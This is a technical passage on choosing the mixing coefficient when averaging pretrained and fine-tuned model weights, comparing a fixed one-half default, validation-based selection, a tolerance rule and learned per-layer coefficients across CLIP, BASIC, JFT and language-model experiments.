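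A coefficient of one half also did well on test sets from the fine-tuning distribution. Across seven image classification datasets, including ImageNet, the interpolated model beat the fine-tuned ViT-L/14@336px model by 0.6 to 2.8 points and came within 0.6 points of the result with the best α on each.

Wortsman and colleagues then tried six more shifts. Two are new versions of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, collected by other researchers, and two test whether a model classifies neighbouring video frames correctly. The last two are the satellite images and camera-trap photographs, which come from different places than the fine-tuning data. Scores are percentages. The satellite score is accuracy in the worst region, and the camera-trap score is macro F1, which gives every species equal weight.

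| Shift | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α | Regret of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 1.0 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 0.2 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 1.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 | 6.3 |

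An α of one half beat the fine-tuned model on all six datasets, by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and never lost more than 0.3 points on the reference data. The largest gain and the largest regret were both on YTBB-Robust. Fine-tuning the classifier had lowered accuracy there so much that interpolating halfway recovered 23.2 points and still left the model 6.1 points less accurate than before fine-tuning. A parabola through the scores at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 peaks at about α = 0.07, with an accuracy of 96.0%, which matches the score Wortsman and colleagues report for the best α.

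There is strong evidence that a fixed default does better than fine-tuning on these shifts. The separate claim that it is close to the best α held on five of the six.

### When one half is the safest choice

There is also a theoretical argument for one half, which Wortsman and colleagues do not make. It uses the quadratic model's formula for regret, ½·κ·(α̂ − α_D)². Suppose every possible target has the same curvature κ, and that its best coefficient α_D could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The worst target for a given α̂ is then the one whose best value lies at the farther end of the path, so the largest possible regret is

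½·κ·[max(α̂, 1 − α̂)]²

The worst possible regret is smallest at α̂ = ½, which is equally far from both ends, and there it equals κ/8. A choice that minimizes the worst possible regret is called minimax. With κ = 60, the value that suited the CLIP ViT-B/16 sweep, regret is at most 7.5 points. Choosing α̂ = 0.7 instead would raise that maximum to 14.7 points.

The answer changes if either assumption does. If the best value must lie between a and b, the minimax choice is their midpoint, as in the earlier compromise between two targets. If targets at the two ends have different curvatures κ_a and κ_b, the two worst regrets are equal at

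α̂ = (√κ_a·a + √κ_b·b) / (√κ_a + √κ_b)

which is closer to the end where the curve bends more sharply. For example, if α_D can be 0 or 1 and the curve for the target at 0 bends four times as sharply, the minimax choice is one third.

In the ViT-B/16 sweep, the curvature of accuracy near its peak is about three times as large for ImageNet-A as for ImageNetV2. With their peaks at 0.30 and 0.70, the formula moves the compromise modestly, from 0.50 to about 0.45.

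The assumption about the range is much less accurate. For any one model, the best values for the five ImageNet shifts span only part of the path, and which part depends on the model. Wortsman and colleagues published sweeps for four models besides the two CLIP models. Three of them, ALIGN and two sizes of BASIC, learned from image-text pairs, as CLIP did. The fourth is a ViT-H/14 image classifier pretrained on JFT-300M, a dataset with about 18,000 classes. The researchers built its zero-shot classifier by matching 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand. The table covers end-to-end fine-tuning, and its last column is based on the largest regret of each α in the published sweeps on any of the five shifts.

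| Model | Change in ImageNet accuracy from fine-tuning | Change in mean shifted accuracy | Worst regret at α = 0.5 | α with the smallest worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | +1.9 | −7.8 | 3.3 | 0.15 (regret 0.3) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | +9.6 | −4.7 | 1.1 | 0.40 (regret 0.4) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | +13.0 | −4.3 | 2.4 | 0.40 (regret 1.1) |
| BASIC-M | +4.8 | −1.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 (regret 0.5) |
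| ALIGN | +11.8 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 0.50 (regret 1.2) |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | +12.5 | +4.5 | 2.4 | 0.70 (regret 0.7) |

One half is the best compromise for only one of the six models. The best compromise ranges from 0.15 to 0.70, and it rises or stays the same as the change in shifted accuracy goes from a large loss to a gain. The quadratic model gives the same dependence on the two endpoints for individual test sets. A value near the middle would be sensible if all six models had to share one, but in practice they don't. For BASIC-L, the default gives a regret of up to 3.3 points on a shift, while another α would have kept every regret to at most 0.3 points.

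Interpolating at one half can also give lower accuracy under distribution shift than leaving the pretrained model unchanged. The pretrained BASIC-L model averages 84.1% on the shifts, while the model at α = 0.5 averages 83.4%. The pretrained model was already so accurate that fine-tuning improved ImageNet accuracy only slightly and greatly reduced accuracy on the shifts.

For the JFT model, by contrast, one half is too low. At α = 0.5, ImageNet accuracy is 82.9%, 2.5 points below the fine-tuned model. At α = 0.8, the value Wortsman and colleagues highlight for this model, ImageNet accuracy is 85.2% and mean shifted accuracy is 72.0%, compared with 72.1% at one half. The default therefore loses 2.3 points on the reference distribution and gains only 0.1 points under shift. Even on the half-and-half average that produced the "0 to 0.4" range for CLIP, its regret is 1.1 points.

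### The same α after short and long fine-tuning

One reason the best value moves is that α is a fraction of a distance, and the distance depends on how long and how aggressively someone fine-tuned. Suppose, to keep things simple, that fine-tuning moves the weights in a straight line and stops at distance ℓ from the pretrained model. Interpolation with coefficient α puts the model at distance s = αℓ. If the error on a target depends on that distance as c + ½·h·(s − s*)², where s* is the best distance and h the curvature per unit of distance, then substituting s = αℓ gives

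error(α) = c + ½·hℓ²·(α − s*/ℓ)²

The best coefficient is therefore s*/ℓ, and the curvature κ along the path is hℓ². If the best distance for a target is 1, the best α is 0.8 after a short run that stops at 1.25 and 0.25 after a long run that stops at 4. Setting α = 0.5 in both cases would move the first model too little, to 0.625, and the second too far, to 2. The long run's path is 3.2 times as long, so its κ is about ten times as large, and the same error in α raises the target loss about ten times as much.

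In this picture, one half is optimal only when fine-tuning has gone twice as far as s*, the best distance for the target. If training stops before s*, the best α is above 1, so averaging does not help.

Real fine-tuning does not follow a straight line, so these numbers are only illustrative. There is one case where the link between α and the length of training is exact, however. Many practitioners keep an exponential moving average of the weights during training: after every step, the new average is β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the current weights, with β slightly below 1. Wortsman and colleagues compare two versions. One starts the average at the pretrained weights. The other starts it at zero and rescales the result at the end so that the starting point leaves no trace. They show that the first version equals an interpolation between the pretrained model and the second version,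 with

α = 1 − β^T

where T is the number of training steps. With β = 0.9999, this gives an α of 0.39 after 5,000 steps and 0.92 after 25,000. Someone who leaves β alone and trains five times as long has changed the mixing coefficient a great deal without touching any setting called α. The reverse holds too: keeping α at 0.5 for both runs amounts to using a different β for each.

More fine-tuning data can instead raise the best α. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned linear classifiers on 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 examples per class, for seven datasets. With one example per class, the pretrained model beat the fine-tuned classifier, and the best ensembles stayed close to the pretrained end. Higher values of α did better with more examples, presumably because the classifier had learned more worth keeping. Extra steps on the same examples mostly move the weights farther from the pretrained model.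 Knowing only that a model was "fine-tuned for longer" is therefore not enough to decide whether to raise or lower α from one half.

### When the pretrained endpoint is weak

Averaging helps when the two models have complementary strengths. In the quadratic model, accuracy at α = 0.5 exceeds the average of the two endpoint accuracies by κ/8, whatever the best α is. For ViT-B/16, averaged over the five shifts, the endpoints have a mean accuracy of 56.0% and the midpoint has 63.0%. This gain of 7 points is close to the 7.5 that the formula gives with κ = 60.

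On Camelyon, a tumour dataset whose reference and shifted images come from different hospitals, the model averaged at α = 0.5 did about as well as choosing at random between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models for each image. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* reports that CLIP at α = 0.5 scored 75.7% on the reference distribution and 70.6% under shift, while the fine-tuned model (α = 1) scored 99.5% and 94.3%, almost 24 points higher on both. Zero-shot CLIP scored near 50%, so the midpoints between the two models' accuracies are about 75% and 72%.

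A coefficient of one half can work well even when the pretrained model scores badly. On the camera-trap images of iWildCam, the pretrained CLIP model scored only 15.5 and the fine-tuned model 39.9, yet α = 0.5 reached 46.1, far above the average of the two, 27.7. On the satellite images, α = 0.5 reached 49.5, against an average of 34.9. Whether one half works more plausibly depends on whether the pretrained model does better than guessing. iWildCam has 182 species, so a score of 15.5 is much better than guessing. Camelyon has two classes in roughly equal numbers, so a classifier that is right half the time there is doing no better than guessing.

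This kind of failure can at least be detected without target data. Reference accuracy on Camelyon fell by as much as shifted accuracy did, so testing once on held-out reference images would have revealed the problem. A user of BASIC-L would get no such warning, because the model's ImageNet accuracy at α = 0.5 is as high as anywhere on the path.

A milder version of the problem may occur in reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would prefer them. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on preference labels that a 1-billion-parameter model had produced. The training prompts came from one dataset of helpfulness judgements, HelpSteer3, and the researchers tested the result on two others, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback. They measured how many points more accurate the large model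 was than the small one that had taught it:

| Method | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Weight interpolation, α = 0.75 | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping on source validation data | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on distance from pretrained weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |

Most papers define α as the fine-tuned model's share of the weights. Mixing in a quarter of the pretrained weights (α = 0.75) helped on both targets and lowered the source score by a third of a point. Le and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and used 0.75 in their main comparison, which suggests that one half did no better. That would not be surprising, because an ordinary chat model has no trained component for scoring responses. The pretrained endpoint is therefore probably close to guessing at this task, even though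 its internal features are useful.

Like a fixed α, early stopping needs no target data, and it improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all three columns of the table. The penalty did too, although its strength is another number to choose. The comparison covers one model family and one source dataset, so it is weak evidence for ranking the methods in general.

### When the best value lies beyond the fine-tuned model

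Every value of α considered so far moves the fine-tuned model back towards the pretrained one. This assumes that fine-tuning has done some harm worth undoing. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that whether this is true depends on the kind of training. The researchers trained each of five Qwen language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems in several ways. These included supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce fixed worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. They then measured accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and seven general ones, such as trivia questions and following instructions.

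Supervised fine-tuning taught more mathematics to the larger models but also made them forget more. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised mathematics accuracy from 31.3% to 47.3% and lowered general accuracy from 51.4% to 48.5%. Reinforcement learning raised mathematics accuracy to 45.4% and general accuracy slightly, to 52.1%.

Xu and colleagues next scaled each weight change by nine coefficients from 0 to 2. Values up to 1 are ordinary interpolation, and values above 1 continue in the same direction past the trained model. They looked for "sweet spots", coefficients at which both mathematics and general accuracy were higher than for the trained model. The sweet spots lay between 0 and 1 after supervised fine-tuning, as the work on CLIP would suggest, but above 1 after reinforcement learning. In the second case, a default of one half moves the weights in the wrong direction, since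 it removes part of what the model has learned when there is almost no forgetting to repair.

The distance argument offers one explanation. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs, so they may have moved past the best point while the others stopped short of it. Xu and colleagues warn that learning rate and training progress can move the sweet spots. But they also describe this pattern in new models trained to imitate either the supervised or the reinforcement-learned model, all at the lower learning rate. The difference in learning rate is therefore unlikely to fully explain the pattern.

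The experiment was small, with one training seed and so few coefficients that it could locate a sweet spot only roughly (the grid included 0.4 and 0.6 but not 0.5). The researchers also identified the sweet spots from the same benchmarks that they report, so a practitioner without general-capability tests could not have found them this way. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of training is a reason to check how a language model was trained before using a default taken from image classifiers. After supervised fine-tuning with visible forgetting, one half is a reasonable first guess. After reinforcement learning that has left general accuracy intact, the unaveraged model is the better default.

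## Selecting on held-out reference data

A fixed default makes no use of the held-out reference data that most practitioners have. With these data, they can treat α like a learning rate and keep whichever value scores best. The procedure is:

1. Set aside part of the labelled data before fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tune on the rest.
3. Build the averaged model at each value of α on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
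4. Measure each model's accuracy on the held-out examples.
5. Keep the α with the highest accuracy.

The examples in step 4 must be new to the model. A fine-tuned model does unusually well on its own training examples, so scoring on those would push the choice towards α = 1. The grid can be coarse, since with steps of 0.1 the best α is at most 0.05 from a grid point. In the quadratic model with κ = 50, the curvature that suited ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/16, being off by 0.05 lowers reference accuracy by about 0.06 points. The grid should include 1, because on some datasets, such as Camelyon, the fine-tuned model does best without interpolation.

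### The procedure in FLYP and DiVE

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, used this procedure to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP. Their own method, FLYP, keeps the loss function from pretraining. It turns each class label into a caption and goes on training both encoders to match images with captions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the image encoder and a classifier. For each method they tried ten values of α and kept the one with the highest reference validation accuracy. They also chose the learning rate, the weight decay and the stopping point on reference validation data, and used shifted data only for the final scores. The table gives their results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and the mean of its five shifts:

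| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet, no averaging | Shifts, no averaging | ImageNet, validated α | Shifts, validated α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary end-to-end | 81.3 | 54.9 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| Penalty on distance from pretrained weights | 81.7 | 57.8 | 82.2 | 61.4 |
| Classifier first, then end-to-end | 81.7 | 60.3 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.1 |

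Averaging improved both scores for every method, even though no shifted data was used to choose α. Under shift, FLYP is level with the two-stage method without averaging and leads it by 1.3 points with averaging, while its lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.8.

Selection on reference data is a good way to compare methods because every method gets the same rule and the same information, and none benefits from researchers having looked at the shifted labels. The comparison is still not perfectly fair, since a method whose reference accuracy happens to peak at a lower α gets more averaging, and probably a better shifted score as a result. Goyal and colleagues address this problem on ImageNet by also plotting each method's whole interpolation path. At any given ImageNet accuracy, FLYP has the highest shifted accuracy, so its lead there does not depend on how anyone chooses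 α.

The procedure does not optimise shifted accuracy. In Goyal and colleagues' results, the averaged model from ordinary fine-tuning scores 48.1% on ImageNet-A and 74.9% on ImageNet-R. On the path that Wortsman and colleagues measured for the same architecture, the model at α = 0.70 scores almost the same, 47.4% and 75.2%, and its mean shifted accuracy is 2.9 points below the best on the path. If the two fine-tuning runs were similar, a different α could have raised the mean shifted accuracy of the averaged model from ordinary fine-tuning by nearly 3 points.

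The protocol is still in use. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, followed it with a grid from 0.1 to 0.9. Their method, DiVE, adds a constraint to FLYP, which they compute on a separate collection of captioned images. Fine-tuning may move the vectors of these images and captions, but it should move them all in the same direction by the same amount, so that their relative positions survive. Besides ImageNet and the five shifts, the researchers tested zero-shot accuracy on ten other datasets, including flowers, pets and aircraft:

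| ViT-B/16 model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts | Mean of ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| FLYP, averaged | 82.5 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| DiVE, averaged | 82.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |

DiVE without averaging beats FLYP with averaging by 0.9 points under shift and 6.4 on the other datasets. Averaging adds only 0.3 and 0.9 points to DiVE's scores. Perhaps DiVE does so little damage to the pretrained model that averaging has little to repair. Its ImageNet accuracy may also peak close to α = 1, so that validation would lead to very little averaging even if more would help under shift. We can't tell which explanation is right from scores at a single validated α.

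The selection does not use the last column, where the averaged FLYP model is still 8.7 points below the pretrained model. The ImageNet validation scores would not show this gap.

### The cost under shift

The sweeps by Wortsman and colleagues show how much shifted accuracy one gives up by taking the ImageNet maximum. Where several values of α tie for that maximum, the table gives a range:

| CLIP model and fine-tuning | α at the ImageNet maximum | Mean shifted accuracy there | Regret | Regret of α = 0.5 |
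|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 0.65–0.75 | 61.4–59.8 | 2.1–3.7 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16, classifier only | 0.90 | 58.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, end-to-end | 0.60–0.70 | 76.0–74.9 | 1.4–2.5 | 0.5 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, classifier only | 0.80–0.95 | 74.8–73.3 | 1.1–2.6 | 0.0 |

In all four sweeps, tuning α on held-out ImageNet data gives lower accuracy under distribution shift than setting α to 0.5, but raises ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Tuning is still much better than not averaging. For the two end-to-end models, the tuned α is 6.0 to 7.6 points more accurate under shift than the fine-tuned endpoint.

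The regret depends heavily on the target. For the end-to-end ViT-B/16 model, it is at most 0.1 points on ImageNetV2 but 5.7 to 8.6 points on ImageNet-A. Its average regret, measured against each shift's own best α, is 2.5 to 4.1 points, in line with the 4 points that Oh and colleagues found for ViT-B/32.

ImageNet accuracy also barely changes near its maximum. For ViT-B/16, every α from 0.55 to 0.90 gives ImageNet accuracy within 0.5 points of the maximum, while mean accuracy on the shifts falls from 62.6% to 56.6%. For ViT-L/14, the corresponding range is 0.45 to 0.90, and mean accuracy on the shifts falls from 77.2% to 71.2%. Accuracy on the shifts peaks at a smaller α than ImageNet accuracy does, so it is already falling steadily in these ranges.

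In one case involving satellite images, selecting by reference accuracy would lead to the wrong model. Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned model had 73.3% accuracy on the reference regions, compared with 73.0% for the interpolated model at α = 0.5. A practitioner choosing between the two on validation data would pick the fine-tuned model, gaining 0.3 points on the reference regions but losing 3.5 points on the worst shifted region.

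Goyal and colleagues may have had the same problem. On iWildCam, averaging with a validated α improved none of their baselines. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 48.1 on reference data and 35.0 under shift both with and without averaging, as would happen if validation had picked α = 1.

### How many validation examples it takes

So far the reference accuracies have been treated as exact, but a practitioner estimates them from a finite sample. If a model's true accuracy is p and the validation set has n examples, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

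√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with an accuracy of 82.6%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.7 points with 500 examples and 0.38 points with 10,000. About 95% of measurements are within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a measurement with 500 examples could easily be off by 3 points, six times the 0.5-point difference between the accuracy at α = 0.55 and the maximum.

Comparing models on the same examples helps a great deal. Neighbouring models on the path make mostly the same mistakes, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together. Only the examples that exactly one of the two models gets right affect the difference. If these make up a fraction d of the data and the true difference in accuracy is δ, the standard error of the measured difference is

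√((d − δ²)/n)

The sweeps do not give d. The table assumes 4%, for two models with nearly equal accuracy:

| Validation examples | One model | Difference, separate samples | Difference, same sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

For ViT-B/16, α = 0.55 and α = 0.70 give ImageNet accuracies of 82.1% and 82.6%. On 500 examples, the expected difference is two or three images, and the worse model would score higher about a quarter of the time. On 10,000 examples, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The accuracies at α = 0.70 and α = 0.80 differ by only 0.1 points. Even if d, the fraction of examples that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly, were only 3%, telling them apart with 95% confidence would take well over 100,000 examples, more than twice the size of ImageNet's validation set.

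With a small validation set, the chosen α depends partly on chance, and shifted accuracy can vary by up to 6 points across the flat top of the reference curve. More reference data would settle the choice on the reference peak, but the regret of 2.1 to 3.7 points would remain.

The problem is worst when labels are scarce. In their few-shot experiments, Goyal and colleagues used validation sets as small as the training sets, with k of 4, 16 or 32. At an accuracy of 75%, a sample of 32 has a standard error of 7.7 points. To reduce this noise, they repeated each experiment on 50 random draws and chose the settings with the lowest average validation loss. This makes the comparison of methods steadier, but someone with a single set of 32 labelled examples can't do it. *RoFt-Mol*, the benchmark on molecules, cuts its training sets to as few as 50 molecules but leaves the validation sets at full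 size, which also reduces the noise but assumes labels that would be scarce in practice. With only a few dozen validation examples, a coefficient of one half is probably a better choice than the one that scores highest on them.

Selection also biases the winning score slightly upward, because the highest of several noisy scores probably benefited from noise. Suzuki and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy on the public validation set, which they also used to tune the strength of DiVE's constraint. If they chose α on those images too, some of DiVE's 0.1-point gain from averaging could come from this bias. With d at 4%, a difference measured on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.09 points, nearly as large as the gain. The shifted scores do not have this bias, because they were not used to choose α.

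### The tolerance rule

If a wide range of α performs nearly as well as the best value on reference data, one can choose within that range on other grounds, such as evidence that smaller values tend to work better under distribution shift. The tolerance rule does this by taking the smallest α whose reference accuracy is within a stated margin of the highest on the path.

The quadratic model shows why a small margin can go a long way. Let κ_ref and κ_shift be the curvatures for the reference data and the shift, and suppose the shift's peak is a distance D below the reference peak. By the regret formula, lowering α by t from the reference peak costs ½·κ_ref·t² points on reference data. It gains

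κ_shift·(D·t − ½·t²)

points under the shift. For small t, the cost depends on t² and the gain on t, so the first steps down are cheap. With D = 0.3, κ_ref = 50 and κ_shift = 60, lowering α by 0.1 costs 0.25 points and gains 1.5. In the ViT-B/16 sweep, going from 0.70 to 0.60 costs 0.2 and gains 1.3.

If the margin is m points, the rule lowers α by √(2m/κ_ref). For m = 1 and κ_ref = 50 this is 0.2, which takes ViT-B/16 from 0.70 to 0.50. The table applies the rule to the actual sweeps for the two end-to-end models:

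| Margin on ImageNet | ViT-B/16: α | ViT-B/16: shifted accuracy | ViT-L/14: α | ViT-L/14: shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 61.4 | 0.60 | 76.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 62.6 | 0.45 | 77.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 63.0 | 0.40 | 77.3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 63.3 | 0.30 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 63.4 | 0.25 | 77.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.0 | 0.20 | 76.7 |

A margin of 1 point recovers most of the lost accuracy, with a regret of 0.5 for ViT-B/16 and 0.1 for ViT-L/14. For the two models in which only the classifier was fine-tuned, the same margin gives α = 0.60 and regrets of 0.6 and 0.2.

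This retrospective calculation makes the rule look better than it would in practice, because the ImageNet accuracies are published test figures and a practitioner would have noisier validation estimates. A margin of 2 points looks best across the four sweeps, with regrets of 0.2 or less, but choosing it for that reason would be tuning on the distribution shifts.

Averaged over these four models, the rule is also no better under shift than the fixed default. It should do better than the default on models for which 0.5 is a poor choice. For BASIC-L, fine-tuning improved ImageNet accuracy by only 1.9 points, and α = 0.5 added another 0.4. A parabola that peaks at 0.5 and passes through these values would put the one-point rule at about 0.17, close to the best compromise over the five shifts, 0.15. For the JFT model, ImageNet accuracy is 2.5 points below the fine-tuned model at α = 0.5 and 0.2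 below at α = 0.8, so the rule would choose a value between 0.5 and 0.8. The best compromise was 0.70. These are rough estimates, but in both cases the rule moves α from 0.5 in the right direction using only reference data.

### Setting the margin

The size of the margin is a value judgement about how much accuracy on familiar inputs to give up for protection against unfamiliar ones. In the sweep, using a one-point margin instead of none moves α for ViT-B/16 from 0.65 to 0.50, which loses 0.9 points on ImageNet and gains 1.6 under shift. That raises average accuracy only if more than 36% of inputs come from shifts like these five. For ViT-L/14, the threshold is 41%. Someone who expects 10% of inputs to be shifted would lose a little accuracy on average, but might accept the loss if errors on unfamiliar inputs were more serious.

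Sampling error is a poor basis for the margin because it measures uncertainty about reference accuracy, which is unrelated to how far the target differs from the reference. The one-standard-error rule from statistics sets the margin this way, taking the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. For ViT-B/16 with 500 validation examples, the margin would be 1.7 points, giving α = 0.45 and a shifted accuracy of 63.3%. With 10,000 examples, it would shrink to 0.38 points, giving α = 0.60 and a shifted accuracy of 61.9%, so collecting more reference data would make the model worse under shift.

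Sampling error still affects the tolerance rule. With 500 images, a one-point margin is five images, about the size of the noise in a paired comparison, so the rule can stop too early or go too far. A practitioner could first smooth the measured accuracies, for instance by fitting a parabola to the values near the peak.

### When the pretrained model is weak

With a weak pretrained model, reference accuracy usually drops quickly as α falls, so the tolerance rule keeps α high. On Camelyon, setting α to one half lowered reference accuracy by almost 24 points, so any reasonable margin would exclude that value. For the satellite images, Wortsman and colleagues report reference accuracies of 28.0% for the pretrained model, 73.0% at one half, 73.3% for the fine-tuned model and 74.8% at the best α. A one-point margin excludes both one half and the fine-tuned model. If the curve has a single peak,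 the rule gives a value between one half and 1.

On the reference cameras of iWildCam, by contrast, the rule would choose one half or less. Pretrained CLIP scored only 15.1 there, but α = 0.5 reached 55.8, as high as any point on the path. Testing the averaged models directly on validation data avoids having to guess their performance from the endpoints.

The rule fails when the pretrained model is good on the reference data and bad on the target. Lowering α then hurts target performance much more than reference performance, and the practitioner can measure only the latter. Suppose the target's best α is 0.2 above the reference peak. With κ = 60, the regret at the reference peak is 1.2 points. Lowering α by another 0.2, as a one-point margin does for ViT-B/16, raises the regret to 4.8 points. The rule assumes that shifts favour smaller values of α than the reference data do. All four CLIP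 sweeps support this for the average of five shifts, but zero-shot CLIP handles all five well.

### Learning the coefficients by gradient descent

One can also choose α by gradient descent on a validation loss instead of a grid search. For a single coefficient this makes very little difference, because a grid with steps of 0.1 already comes within about 0.06 points of the reference maximum in the quadratic model. Gradient descent would find the same peak more precisely. For ViT-B/16, it would settle near α = 0.70, where ImageNet accuracy peaks, even though lowering α to 0.60 would add 1.3 points under distribution shift.

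The method makes more sense with many coefficients. Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaWiSE*, give each tensor, meaning each separate block of weights in the network, its own coefficient, for a total of 499. Their model matches sounds, images and text, and learns new classes in successive phases. The endpoints are two versions of it, one from ordinary sequential fine-tuning and one from a training method designed to reduce forgetting. Both stay frozen while the coefficients change. Each coefficient is α_p = σ(β_p), where the function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and its gradient is

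∂L/∂β_p = α_p·(1 − α_p)·⟨∇L, θ₁ − θ₀⟩

Here L is the loss on the fitting data, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the averaged tensor. θ₀ and θ₁ are that tensor's values at the two endpoints, where θ₁ comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The angle brackets denote an inner product, whose sign indicates whether moving the tensor towards θ₁ would raise or lower the loss. With a single global coefficient, the same formula applies to all the weights at once.

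A single coefficient is the special case in which all 499 are equal, so the lowest fitting loss with separate coefficients can't be higher than the lowest with one, as Jain and colleagues point out. Gradient descent doesn't always find that minimum. Some fits that start from 0.5 end with a higher loss than one of the endpoints, and the researchers then restart from 0.99 or 0.01.

A lower fitting loss is useful only if the fitting data resemble the target. Here they largely do, because the coefficients are fitted to 840 stored examples from earlier phases plus a sample from the current one, and the tests cover the same phases. Even so, the learned coefficients beat a fixed blend of the same two models on only 25 of 36 retrieval measures.

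Extra coefficients can make the choice even less certain when the target distribution is shifted in an unknown way. Suppose a network has two groups of layers with coefficients a and b, and reference accuracy depends only on their average, with a peak at 0.7. Gradient descent from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (0.7, 0.7). The settings (0.4, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.4) are just as good on reference data, and either one might do much better on the target. Which of the three the search finds depends on where it starts.

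*RoFt-Mol* proposes using a validation loss to set layer-by-layer coefficients for molecular models. This approach faces the same difficulty whenever the validation molecules are unlike the target. Some of the benchmark's tests reduce that difficulty. One split sorts molecules by size before dividing them into training, validation and test sets, so the validation molecules fall between the other two sets in size. Such validation data contain information about the direction of the shift, which held-out examples from the fine-tuning distribution do not.

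## Rules based on the link between reference and shifted accuracy

If reference accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift always rose and fell together, the α that is best on held-out reference data would also be best under shift. The two nearly do so across many collections of separately trained models, which suggests but does not guarantee that the α with the highest reference accuracy will also work well under shift.

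### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on a shifted dataset. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell close to a rising straight line on many shifts. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

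The line is straight only after a rescaling called the probit transform. It replaces an accuracy p with the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a percentage point counts for more near 100% than near 50%. Writing Φ for the function that turns z back into p, the line is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b

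*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured a slope of a = 0.946 and an intercept of b = −0.309 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit value of 0.842. The line maps this to 0.946 × 0.842 − 0.309 = 0.487, or 68.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2.

The table gives some of the fits that Miller and colleagues report. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

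| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

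For some shifts, no line usefully relates reference accuracy to shifted accuracy. Among models with 95% reference accuracy on Camelyon, the tumour dataset, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Whether a useful line exists can therefore depend on a detail of the shift that no one can check without target data.

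### Effective robustness

The line also provides a baseline for judging how robust a model is. A model with higher reference accuracy usually has higher shifted accuracy too, so a raw score under shift mixes general quality with robustness. Effective robustness separates them by measuring a model's height above the line:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

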